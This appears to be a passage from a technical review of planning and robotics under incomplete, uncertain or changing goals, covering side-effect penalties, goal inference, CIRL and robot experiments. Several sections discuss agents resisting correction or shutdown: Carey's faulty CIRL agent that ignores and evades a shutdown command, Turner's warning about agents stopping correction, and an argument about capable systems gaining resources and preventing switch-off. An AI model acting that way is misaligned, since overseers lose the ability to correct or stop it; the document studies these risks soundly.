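Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that these failures have a common cause. People choose a goal by imagining what the agent will do with it, and the imagined agent may have different abilities or surroundings from the real one. The tea drinker thinks "make a cup of tea" is a complete order because they imagine the robot fetching a ladder, climbing it and taking the good leaves, which would lead to good tea, but the real robot cannot climb ladders. People can also start from an accurate picture and fail to think through what follows from it.

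In a harsher example from Mechergui and Sreedharan's later paper, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor has mixed them up, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the unsafe switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works both under the person's beliefs and in reality. The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches, however. A reward for ending up in the safe state would look right to the supervisor and make the robot press the correct switch. So a goal that describes the outcome can still work when the person is wrong about how to achieve it, while an instruction to press a particular switch would fail.

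Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, list more specific ways a goal can end up incomplete. A person may not think of a side effect, may not know that the planning model has a term for it, or may misjudge what a term covers, such as the size below which an object counts as "small". The model may have no term for the side effect, or may wrongly rule it out as impossible. Untrained users may also expect the planner to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

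Planning research could overlook incomplete goals for so long because the same people usually wrote the model and the goal by hand, and put into the model only what the task needed. A hand-built model of making tea might contain no facts about the quality of the leaves, so any plan that produces tea would count as correct. Someone who sets a goal for a model learned from data may not know what the model contains. But the model may include facts about leaf quality that a planner could use to detect that the goal leaves it out.

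### Why "is that all you want?" fails

Suppose the robot asks, "Are you sure you only need a cup of tea?" The person judges the order by what they believe about the kitchen, expects it to lead to good tea, and honestly says yes. They would say yes whether or not the order was adequate in the real kitchen, so the answer gives the robot no reason to change its plan, and the question has no value of information.

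Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest asking about particular facts instead. "Would you mind if I used the tin at the bottom of the cupboard?" raises a possibility that the person had not considered. This works even for the water, which nobody thinks to mention. But it can require many questions. If 30 facts describe the kitchen and one is already in the order, the robot may have to ask about up to 29 others. To shorten the list, their method asks the person for a plan. If that plan would achieve everything the person wants, given how they picture the kitchen, the intended goal can contain only facts that are true at the end of the plan. Here those include the good leaves and the position of the ladder, and an algorithm chooses which to ask about first. The robot needs to know how the person pictures the kitchen, and it can ask only about facts in its own model.

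Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the robot can achieve the intended goal with at most K questions. This means the decision is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

The proof converts any ordinary planning problem into one with an unclear goal. The intended goal is the original goal, and the person wrongly believes that the robot has a single action that achieves it. The robot may ask about every fact. It can then succeed exactly when the original problem has a solution.

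All the difficulty in this construction comes from the original planning problem. With unlimited questions, the robot can remove all its uncertainty about the goal, leaving only ordinary planning, which is already PSPACE-complete. So the theorem shows that planning for an unclear goal is at least as hard as ordinary planning, but not that it is any harder. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and planners solve many practical problems quickly.

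### Side effects as omitted conditions

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) identifies a plan's side effects in a classical model as the facts that differ between the first and last states, excluding those in the goal. A robot making tea might empty the kettle, move a cup and wet the worktop, when its owner minds only the wet worktop. To rule that out, the owner could add "the worktop is dry" to the goal. A harmful side effect therefore usually makes false a condition that was true before the robot started and that the goal omitted.

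*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that side effects can occur even when the objective matches what the user wants, because the agent's model is incomplete. In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If the robot's model does not include this effect, adding "the rug is clean" to the goal will not help, because the plan will still satisfy that condition in the model.

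The simplest remedy is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts. Amodei and colleagues explain that this fails in general because an agent penalized for any distance from the starting state will also try to stop other people from changing things. This fault doesn't appear in classical planning, where only the agent's actions change the state.

Klassen and colleagues therefore also count a narrower kind of side effect, where a plan prevents someone else from reaching a goal. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil that animals cannot cross. If it drives straight to a factory, it cuts off all three places that a beaver and a raccoon might want to reach, but if it cleans up some of the oil on its way, it cuts off only one. Someone still has to tell the planner which goals to protect.

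### Keeping options open

Another approach is to assume that the rest of the objective will come later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe an agent that starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At some time t, which its actions cannot influence, a person tells it the true one, and from then on it acts optimally. Until then it should choose its actions to maximise the expected value of

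Σ γ^i · R̄(s_i) + γ^t · V̄(s_t),

where the sum runs over the steps before t. R̄(s) is the average reward for being in state s across the possible objectives. V̄(s) is the average of the best totals the agent could achieve from s, if it knew the objective in each case. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second term is the value of keeping options open.

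If the person has the same probability p of revealing the objective at each step, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with no hidden objective, whose reward is (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s) and whose discount factor is (1 − p)γ. The less likely the person is to correct it soon, the less weight the agent gives to its options.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead give the agent a bonus for being able to carry out other tasks afterwards:

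bonus(s) = β · Σ F(i) · γ^N_i(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. An impossible task contributes nothing. In this version, each task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal, so the designer doesn't have to list what is valuable. The weight β is as high as possible without stopping the agent from finishing its current task.

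### A vase and a shortcut

Suppose a robot has to take a first-aid kit across a room. It earns 10 points for delivering the kit and loses 1 for each move. The direct route takes two moves but knocks over a vase, while the detour takes four and leaves it standing. If only the stated goal counts, the direct route scores 8 and the detour 6, so the robot breaks the vase.

Suppose that after the fourth move the person will ask for one of two further tasks, with equal probability: turning on a lamp or putting flowers in the vase. Each is worth 6 points after deducting points for its moves. Ignoring discounting, the direct route scores 8 + 6/2 = 11 points in Turner and colleagues' model, because only the lamp would still be possible. The detour scores 6 + 6 = 12, so the robot takes it. Krakovna and colleagues' bonus gives the same scores if β is 6 and the two tasks are equally likely. In both cases,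 the detour is better when the later task, or the bonus, is worth more than 4 points.

Suppose instead that the vase is not in the way, but a colleague is about to take it home. The robot can deliver the kit in two moves, or use two extra moves to take the vase from him first. Delivering the kit directly again scores 11 and taking the vase first scores 12, so the robot takes the vase. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. To prevent it, they count a future task only to the extent that it would also have been possible if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. If the robot had done nothing, the colleague would have taken the vase home, so the flower task no longer counts and taking the vase from him scores only 9. In the shortcut case, the vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing, so the flower task still counts and the robot still takes the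 detour.

| What counts | Direct | Two extra moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal only, vase on the route | 8 | 6 |
| Later tasks too, vase on the route | 11 | 12 |
| Later tasks too, colleague taking the vase | 11 | 12 |
| The same, compared with doing nothing | 11 | 9 |

Turner and colleagues' model has no such comparison, and taking the vase is the correct answer to the problem as stated. The mistake is in the robot's belief, which covers what the person might want but not what the colleague wants. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent may try to stop people from correcting it so it can keep pursuing its current objective.

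Doing nothing is also not always clearly defined. Amodei and colleagues note that stopping suddenly is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. It also matters when the comparison starts. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. If the comparison restarts at each step, a broken vase counts as the default once the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare with inaction from the start of the task. Their proof that this removes the incentive to interfere covers only environments without randomness.

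The future-task bonus gives the robot no reason to use the good leaves first, because the robot can still make a good cup after serving a poor one. Turner and colleagues' model would favour those leaves only if its possible objectives already included good tea.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a diner. An agent with the bonus but no comparison with doing nothing took the dish off the belt in every episode, while an agent with both never did. In another, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could not fully undo the push. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state pushed the box into a corner, because it lost that reward whichever way it pushed. The future-task agent pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved. For larger worlds,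 they had to estimate the bonus with a neural network, which was less reliable. In a test similar to the earlier vase example, the agent using this estimate broke the vase 0.12 times per episode, while the agent using the exact method never broke it.

Turner and colleagues used their score to test an older method, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue randomly chosen objectives. After ten steps, they replaced the agent's objective with one of 1,000 random ones. The agent with this penalty outscored an ordinary one on 780 of them in a world with a box, but on only 493 in a world with a pedestrian, and they could not explain the difference. It did far better than the ordinary agent in both worlds when the new objective was the one the designers had in mind, reaching the exit without the side effect. That supports using the score to measure whether an agent avoids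 the side effects its designers want to prevent, but the pedestrian result gives little reason to expect an advantage for arbitrary objectives.

### The stated goal as evidence

An agent can try to infer the true objective. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes *inverse reward design* as treating the objective a designer wrote down as evidence about the one the designer wanted. The method assumes that the written objective leads to roughly the right behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) similarly treats a person's behaviour as evidence about the objective. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent in this framework is uncertain about its reward function and learns about it by interacting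 with a human expert.

The agent can update its belief by Bayes' rule, as the search robot did, with the person's order as the observation. Suppose a robot considers three possible goals when a person asks for "a cup of tea". People who want herbal tea would usually say so, but they often wouldn't bother to say that they want good tea.

| Candidate goal | Probability before the order | Probability of saying only "a cup of tea" | Probability after the order |
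|---|---|---|---|
| Any tea | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Good tea | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Herbal tea | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

If serving poor tea to someone who wanted good tea is as bad as ten extra actions, using the poor leaves is, on average, as bad as about 5.6 extra actions. Using the good leaves takes only two extra actions and satisfies both of the first two goals. The robot therefore uses the good leaves, although the order did not mention them.

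The person's beliefs about the house affect the middle column of probabilities. If they believe that there are only good leaves in the house, they have no reason to mention quality, and the 0.6 for good tea might rise to 0.95. The probability of good tea after the order is then 0.67. A robot that ignored this belief would infer too much from the person's not mentioning quality.

This kind of inference has drawbacks. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent that responds to its remaining uncertainty by avoiding risk will stay away from beneficial new situations as well as harmful ones. The list of candidates also limits how good the result can be.

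### When the intended goal is not on the list

The main objection to treating the goal as evidence is that more evidence can make the agent confidently wrong. Suppose a person wants tea without milk, but the robot considers only two goals, "good leaves" and "any leaves", and gives them equal probability. It expects the person to send back 30% of its cups if they want good leaves and 10% if any leaves will do. The robot always adds milk, so the person sends back five cups in a row. Each rejection multiplies the odds in favour of "good leaves" by three, and after five they are 243 to 1. The robot is now 99.6% sure that the leaves are the problem, and it may put great effort into finding better ones.

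Neither goal predicted the rejections well, which is the warning sign. Even under "good leaves", the probability of five rejections in a row is only 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Bayes' rule rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, which hides how badly they all fit.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses the objection against the claim that an agent uncertain about its reward will let people shut it down. The claim assumes that the agent will infer from a shutdown command that being off is better than carrying on. In Carey's game, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is either 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. This exceeds 1 for either value of θ,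 so nothing the person says about θ can change the agent's choice. The agent therefore loses 50 points in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the expected result of the game negative. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

Carey acknowledges that the earlier theorems about obedient agents hold if the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct. *Human Control* (2023) later gives conditions under which a CIRL agent respects shutdown, including that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed. These results show when inference is enough, but Carey is concerned with cases where the designers have made a mistake, which is when a shutdown button matters most.

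Carey describes one safeguard, proposed by Milli and others, in which the agent follows instructions for a trial period and acts on its own only if its model predicted them accurately. This catches many errors, but if the model treats two different actions as the same, it can predict every instruction perfectly and the agent can still choose the worse action afterwards.

Carey prefers to make shutdown depend on a small, separate module whose code engineers can verify. In the game, an agent with a hard-coded shutdown command can average 0.9 points. But a faulty agent avoids the states in which the command works if it can, and the average becomes negative again. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also moves safety out of the task objective. It proves, for a broad class of problems, that no single reward can satisfy all five of the standard criteria for an agent that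 accepts correction, and proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with safety ahead of the task. An error in the task goal then cannot outweigh the safety objectives, although somebody still has to specify those correctly.

### Detecting a missing candidate

An agent can also assign some probability to none of its candidates being right. In the milk example, suppose the robot gives "something else" a prior probability of 0.05 and expects the person to send back half the cups in that case. After five rejections the probability of "something else" is 57%, and after ten it is 95%. This doesn't identify the milk as the problem, but it gives the robot a good reason to stop changing the leaves and ask.

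Bobu and colleagues built a more general version for a robot arm that learns from people who guide or push it. The arm estimates what the person cares about together with a number, β (unrelated to the weight on future tasks), for how well that explains their movements:

P(movement | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of the movement under θ).

Each θ is a candidate objective. If β is high, the person's movements are close to optimal for that objective. If β is low for every θ, the robot probably has no suitable candidate, and it learns little from the movements.

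Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup. When they were told to keep the cup away from a laptop, which was one of the robot's candidate objectives, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a candidate, the robot's confidence was low for every demonstration.

The method partly failed when the starting position changed. Some people who kept the cup away from their body now also kept it away from the laptop, and from one such demonstration the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop. The robot was less confident when it used all 12 demonstrations, because some of the others passed close to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as robots consider more candidate objectives, since a larger set is more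 likely to contain a wrong objective that fits the input. A robot would then need more varied input to detect that no single candidate explains all of it.

In a separate study, another 12 people corrected the arm while it moved. When they corrected something the robot had no candidate for, such as the angle of the cup in one task, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the intended behaviour than one that assumed every correction was meaningful. When the robot did have the right candidate, the two did equally well. Estimating β therefore had little downside in these tasks. It kept the robot from learning the wrong thing, but people still had to supply the missing objective.

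### The argument about very capable AI

Some people base a broader argument for risk from AI on misspecified goals. A very capable system could make long-term plans, and the best plan for even a slightly wrong goal might be disastrous for people. The plan might include gaining resources or preventing anyone from switching the system off, since both would help with almost any goal. One objection is that a system can be intelligent without pursuing a goal. A noughts-and-crosses program that searches for winning moves can play identically to one that looks its moves up in a table, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, only the searching program adapts. The argument applies only to systems that resemble the searching program, and people may assume that intelligent systems do so only because they have no better way to predict what those systems will do. The objection doesn't affect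 the argument about systems that do pursue goals, but it suggests building useful systems that don't. One reply is that those systems might not be safe either. People make mistakes too, especially in unfamiliar conditions, and a system guided by them could create such conditions quickly, so its designers would still have to work out what people really want.

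## Robot and simulation experiments with uncertain, unreachable and moving targets

Most experiments on uncertain goals are simulations in which the researchers gave the robot a correct set of possible goals, or a correct probability distribution over them. These experiments can measure how much a robot gains by treating its goal as uncertain, but not whether it would detect that the right goal was missing from the possibilities it was given.

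### The cost of committing to one candidate

In the corridor, a robot that headed for one candidate and replanned later sometimes travelled further than necessary. Saisubramanian and colleagues measured this inefficiency in three simulated tasks. A planetary rover looked for a good mineral sample among several sites, with a cost of 1 for each move, 2 for taking a good sample and 10 for taking a bad one. A rescue robot searched a building for a known number of victims. In both tasks, moves succeeded 80% of the time. The third task was charging an electric car whose departure time was uncertain, so each possible departure time was a candidate goal. The charging schedules came from four months of records at a university.

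The experiments compared an optimal solver, a faster approximate solver called FLARES, and the two commit-and-replan shortcuts, one starting with the most likely candidate and the other with the closest. The table gives the average cost, with planning time in brackets, for the version of each task with the most candidates.

| Task | Optimal | FLARES | Most likely first | Closest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
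| Rover, 9 sites | 34.7 (833 s) | 43.3 (1.7 s) | 50.3 (0.9 s) | 49.5 (0.5 s) |
| Search, 6 locations | 90.9 (267 s) | 103.8 (21 s) | 101.7 (13 s) | 92.9 (20 s) |
| Car, 6 departure times | 3.5 (11 s) | 6.0 (1.1 s) | 7.2 (0.9 s) | 8.2 (0.8 s) |

How much committing raised the average cost depended on the task. Compared with the optimal policy, the shortcuts' costs were 1% to 12% higher in the search problems, 4% to 61% higher in the rover problems, and two to three times as high in the car problems. The gap is probably largest for the car because it gets only one chance. A robot that finds an empty room can try the next one, but a car prepared for the wrong departure time may leave without enough charge. The car results are the least certain, with standard errors of up to about a third of the average cost for the shortcuts.

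On the larger rover map, going from eight sites to nine raised the time for optimal planning from 191 to 833 seconds. FLARES ran faster with the heuristic that Saisubramanian and colleagues designed for uncertain goals than with a standard heuristic in all ten problems, but its policies had higher costs in six.

These simulations leave out the situation in which the corridor robot gained most, because none of them had a landmark like the corridor's sensor. The robot could learn about a candidate only by going there, which reduces the advantage of a planner that anticipates new information. Every simulation also started with all candidates equally likely, so the robot that headed for the most likely one began by choosing at random.

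A real robot then searched a small area with four possible victim locations. It initially assigned the true location a probability of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.9, and its route changed with this starting belief. However, this was a demonstration, and the paper gives no costs for it.

### Steering a person towards a revealing choice

When the uncertain goal belongs to a person, the robot can learn from what the person does next. It can also influence when the person does something informative. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* calls a state a critical decision point if people with different goals would act differently there. The measure is

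M(s) = Σ D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s)),

where the sum covers every pair of goals i and j, π_i gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal i, and D is the difference between two such sets of probabilities. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew, and both need kale. Fetching the kale reveals nothing, but putting it in the bowl or the pan shows which dish it is for. The robot therefore fetches the remaining shared ingredients and leaves the revealing action to the person. To find such moves, it looks four actions ahead and favours actions that would help with many of the possible dishes and lead to a more revealing choice. As printed, the algorithm adds M to a cost that the robot minimises, which would steer it away from critical decision points. The accompanying description implies that M should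 be subtracted.

In simulation, the robot worked with a simulated cook who was making one of 30 recipes. The two took turns, and a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if neither wasted any.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps on average |
|---|---|
| Steering towards critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Steering, but ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
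| Inferring the goal without steering | 11.0 |

The results support the earlier concern about robots that maximise information gain. In a trial, a physical robot using that method fetched an onion while the person was making a smoothie. The robot that ignored earlier actions instead collected combinations of items that no recipe used.

The simulation favoured the new method in some ways. The robot's goal predictor had learned from 300,000 action sequences generated for the same 30 recipes, so its training covered every dish the cook could make. The method that only inferred the goal looked two actions ahead, while the others looked several ahead. The physical robot was tested on two meals, with one of the researchers as the cook. The new method took one extra step for the first meal and three for the second, while the others took between seven and ten.

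The researchers also tested the idea in a game of hide-and-seek, where the other player does not willingly reveal information. The seeker robot had six to eight possible routes for the hider, but did not have the actual one. If the seeker simply approached, the hider saw it and fled, and its escape revealed little about its intended route. The better strategy was to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, move out of sight and watch which way it went. In 30 trials with physical robots, one controlled by a researcher, the seeker using this strategy caught the hider in 27 steps on average. A seeker that approached whenever it saw the hider took 24 more steps, and one that explored at random took 39 more.

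### Rolling a ball to a goal distribution

Many robots have a continuous range of possible targets, which can't be listed the way recipes can in a kitchen. Conkey and Hermans tested their goal distributions with a simulated ball. The planner chose where on a line to release the ball and at what velocity, and could not control it afterwards. Its goal was a Gaussian distribution over where the ball should end up. One part of the floor acted like a patch of ice, and the ball's motion became more random as the ball approached it.

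For each method, Conkey and Hermans simulated 500 rolls, fitted a Gaussian to the final states and calculated its KL divergence from the goal distribution, which would be zero for a perfect match.

| Method | Plans needed | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the divergence | 1 | 0.796 |
| Aim at sampled points, allowing for noise | 50 | 0.770 |
| Aim at sampled points, ignoring noise | 50 | 1.388 |
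| Minimise the cross-entropy | 1 | 2.272 |

Modelling the noise explains much of the gain. The point planner that modelled noise matched the goal distribution about as well as the single distribution plan, while the one that ignored noise had a divergence almost twice as high. Each method has only one result, so the small difference between the two closest divergences, 0.770 and 0.796, may be due to chance. Both point planners also relied on the goal distribution, since their 50 targets were samples from it. The main benefit of planning to the distribution directly was that one plan could replace 50.

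Plans score better when they reproduce the goal distribution's spread, which isn't always the right aim. To match the spread, the divergence plan sent the ball close to the ice, where the extra noise scattered the final positions. The cross-entropy plan avoided the ice and kept the ball in a tight cluster around the centre, which gave it the worst score. In two dimensions, a cluster centred exactly on the goal but with a fifth of the goal distribution's standard deviation has a divergence of 2.26, about the same as the cross-entropy plan's.

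### Grasps the arm cannot reach

On average, the robot arm described earlier could not reach 39.5 of 100 sampled grasp positions. This number varied a lot with the position of the box (standard deviation 17). The positions belonged to six groups, based on the faces of the box. Conkey and Hermans counted a group as unreachable if the arm could not reach at least half of its samples, and on average 2.38 of the six groups were unreachable.

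They then gave their planner all six groups as one goal distribution, without telling it which ones the arm could reach. They ran it ten times for each of 100 box positions, and 96.4% of its plans ended at a reachable group. Choosing a group at random would have succeeded about 60% of the time. The planner can do this because it calculates the hand's final position from the arm's geometry, so every plan ends somewhere the arm can reach. A plan aimed at an unreachable group therefore ends where the goal density is low. In the remaining cases, the solver got stuck on a plan that no small adjustment would improve.

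A simpler planner could sample a grasp, check whether any joint angles would put the hand there, and sample another if not. Conkey and Hermans did not compare their planner with one like this. If each sample independently had a 60% chance of being reachable, three tries would find a reachable grasp 94% of the time and five tries 99%. Their planner would therefore need to be faster or produce better movements to justify its use, and they measured neither. They also ended the experiment once the hand was in position, without testing whether the robot could pick up the box.

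A robot with an arm on a moving base has even more ways to put its hand in the same place. In *MoMa-NMP*, Kan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give their learned planner only a target pose for the hand, which leaves the base and the joints free. They point out that a robot with only a partial view of a room usually can't determine in advance which complete configurations avoid a collision. The planner succeeded on 87.0% of 9,937 simulated problems and in 77.5% of 80 trials in real rooms it had not seen before.

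The simulated problems came from demonstrations that Kan and colleagues had already generated successfully, so every target was known to be reachable. The 87.0% therefore doesn't show how the planner would handle an unreachable target.

A demonstration can overspecify a goal because it ends in one particular arrangement of objects. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a robot that starts from a single demonstration and learns through further interaction which variations are acceptable. The robot can then aim for an acceptable arrangement that is easier to produce than the one it saw.

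### When the robot predicts its own target

Some robots now predict their target from a camera image and an instruction. In *Predicted Futures Are Not Enough*, Chuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict how a scene will develop often did not provide accurate goals. Even after extra training on the tasks, one model put the goal an average of 36 mm from the correct position when stacking cubes and 361 mm away when inserting a peg. The training rewarded accurate predictions of the scene but did not separately reward getting the final position right.

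Chuang and colleagues therefore trained a model to output the goal directly. They compared this with fitting a goal to the object's predicted movement, using the same controller for both.

| Task | Goal error, fitted | Goal error, learned | Success, fitted | Success, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 37.2 mm | 31.5 mm | 46.5% | 81.5% |
| Insert a peg | 40.8 mm | 29.4 mm | 21.9% | 32.8% |
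| Stack cubes | 25.4 mm | 12.8 mm | 54.8% | 86.5% |
| Push a cube | not reported | not reported | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Average success across tasks, including one in which the robot stood a peg upright, rose from 59.9% to 79.7%. The cube-pushing task did not benefit because any position in a broad region counted as success. The value of a more accurate goal therefore depends on how much error the task allows.

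Better goal accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. For picking up a cube, the average error fell by only 6 mm, but the success rate rose by 35 percentage points. The two methods used differently trained versions of the prediction model, and the controller had been trained with errors similar to those of the new method. The experiment compares two complete systems, so it can't separate the effect of learning the goal from these other differences.

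The controller tracks the object and corrects the robot's movements 20 times a second, but the goal stays fixed for the whole attempt. The controller can therefore respond if the object slips in the robot's grip, but it will move the object to the wrong place if the goal is 3 cm too far to the left. In trials on a real arm, the system stacked cubes successfully 73% of the time, and 67% with distracting objects nearby.

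A correct target can also be too far ahead for the planner to use. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests planners that predict the results of short action sequences and choose between them by distance to the target. On 16 simulated manipulation tasks, planning failed when the target lay beyond the five steps the planner predicted. This happened even when the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator, which made every prediction perfect. Suppose a robot hand has to go around a wall to reach a cup. After five steps, the position closest to the cup may be right against the wall, while the correct route starts by moving away from the cup. The planner would then move the hand to the wall, even though its goal and predictions are correct.

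### Intercepting a moving target

The correct target stayed still in all of these robot-arm tests. Conkey and Hermans also had a simulated robot chase a target that moved in a straight line past several obstacles. The robot received noisy readings of the target's position, which became more accurate as the robot got closer. At each step, it used a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine noisy readings with a model of motion, to predict a distribution over where the target would be at the end of its planning period. It planned a path to this distribution, took one step and planned again.

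The robot first planned to go between two obstacles. By step 20, new readings had moved the prediction so far that the robot switched to a route to the right of all the obstacles. It caught the target by step 45 and then moved along with it.

The paper illustrates this with one run and gives no success rate or comparison with another planner. A useful comparison would be a robot that replans just as often but keeps only the filter's best estimate. The filter's belief has a single peak, so both robots would aim for its centre and might take much the same path. The run is therefore better evidence for frequent replanning than for goal distributions. The robot also had an accurate model of how the target moved, and would have had a harder time with an injured man who walked towards the exit, stopped and turned back.

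### How often to reconsider

Replanning at every step makes sense when planning is quick, but when it is slow, an agent has to decide how long to pursue a goal before checking whether it is still worth pursuing. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, created a simulated world to study this decision. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Researchers can change how fast the world changes and how the agent divides its time between thinking and acting. In the first experiments, a filter let the agent ignore most new opportunities and finish what it was doing, unless one looked valuable enough to justify an interruption.

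Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent only has to reach a hole before it disappears. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, while cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning was quick.

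For example, suppose a hole is ten steps away, and taking a step and making a plan each take one unit of time. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 11 units. A cautious agent plans before every step and needs 20, so it is more likely to arrive after the hole has disappeared. But if the hole disappears after the fourth step, the bold agent still walks the remaining six, while the cautious agent notices at once and can choose another hole. If planning took no time, both agents would arrive after ten units, so checking would not delay the cautious agent.

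Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsider in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they are heading for. These agents avoid most of the planning that a cautious agent does and still abandon pointless trips, but they must notice the event and know that it matters.

Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its choice, much like the rule for reading the corridor's sensor. But the agent in Tileworld has an easier problem than a robot working for a person, because it always knows how it earns points and only has to choose which hole to go to. A robot helping in a kitchen may have no direct sign that the person now wants something else.

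### People who change their minds

A robot that assumes a person's goal is fixed can adapt very slowly when the goal changes. Suppose a person begins to make a smoothie, and each of their first eight actions is twice as likely for a smoothie as for a parfait. The odds in favour of a smoothie are then 256 to 1. If the person switches to a parfait and each new action is four times as likely for a parfait, the robot must observe four of them before it considers the two dishes equally likely. By then it may have fetched several things that the person doesn't need.

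In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) developed a robot that tries to detect when a person's goal changes. It keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each made up of actions that could belong to the same recipe, and adds each new action to every subset. When no subset fits a known recipe, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then searches for past actions that might still be useful, discarding the most specialised first. For example, fetching yogurt could be part of making either a smoothie or a parfait, but turning on the blender is much less likely to help with a parfait.

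The simulation tested the robot three times on each of the 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. One simulated person never changed goal, a second changed once, and a third changed once and also had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. If the third person takes about half of the average 28.7 steps, they have roughly a 77% chance of making at least one mistake, so the robot often has to deal with actions that look like a change of goal but aren't.

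The main comparison was with a robot that allows for a change of goal at every step but uses only a short history of actions. When the goal stayed the same, both robots made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task. When it changed, the new robot identified the second goal sooner and made fewer wrong guesses. Methods designed for a fixed goal, including an earlier version of the robot that steers people towards critical decision points, also did worse after a change.

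In a test on a physical robot, a researcher started to make a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new robot recognised the switch to a fruit parfait and helped by fetching oats and adding fruit. The comparison robot had correctly identified the smoothie but did not recognise the parfait until the last step. The test covered a single meal, and the researcher knew what the robot was supposed to detect.

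Some changes of mind would not trigger the test. If a person making plain oatmeal decides to add fruit, their earlier actions also fit the new recipe, so the robot has no reason to infer a switch. This does little harm because all the earlier work is still useful. But if the person starts a dish that is not among the 30 recipes, the robot may correctly detect a change, then search for the new goal in a list that doesn't contain it.

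## Planning experiments in which the agent looks for missing goal conditions

A robot looking for a condition someone left out of a goal needs a list of candidates, as the robot with its 30 recipes did. Several planning experiments get the candidates from the person's mistaken understanding of the task. If the robot knows what the person expects to happen, it can work out which of those results its own plan would not produce and ask about them.

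### From the person's plan to a list of questions

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the person first supplies a plan. For the cup of tea, the person might tell the robot to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves, boil the water and pour. The robot can't climb ladders, so instead of following the plan, it simulates the plan in a model of what the person believes. The facts that are true at the end of the simulation are its candidates for the intended goal.

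The robot then looks for a plan of its own that makes every fact on the list true. If it finds one, it can act without asking. Otherwise, it asks about the facts one at a time. If the answer is yes, it adds the fact to its goal, and gives up if no plan can achieve the new goal. If the answer is no, it drops the fact and checks whether a single plan can achieve the stated goal, the confirmed facts and everything it has not yet asked about. It stops asking as soon as there is such a plan. In the kitchen, the only fact the robot can't make true is that it used the ladder, so one question could be enough.

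To decide what to ask first, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the intended goal:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β · |C(plan) − C(f)|).

C(plan) is the number of actions in the person's plan. C(f) is the fewest actions that would achieve both the stated goal and f, according to the person's model. The parameter β, which is 1 in the experiments, sets how close to optimal the robot expects people's plans to be. The idea is that people who give a longer plan than the stated goal requires probably have a reason for the extra steps.

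Suppose the person's plan has six actions, but they believe that the robot could make tea from the poor leaves in three. Tea from the good leaves needs all six, so it has a weight of 1. Making tea and leaving the ladder by the cupboard would take five actions, which gives a weight of 0.37. A hot kettle comes with any tea, so its weight is only 0.05. Using the ladder would also explain the whole plan, so it too has a weight of 1.

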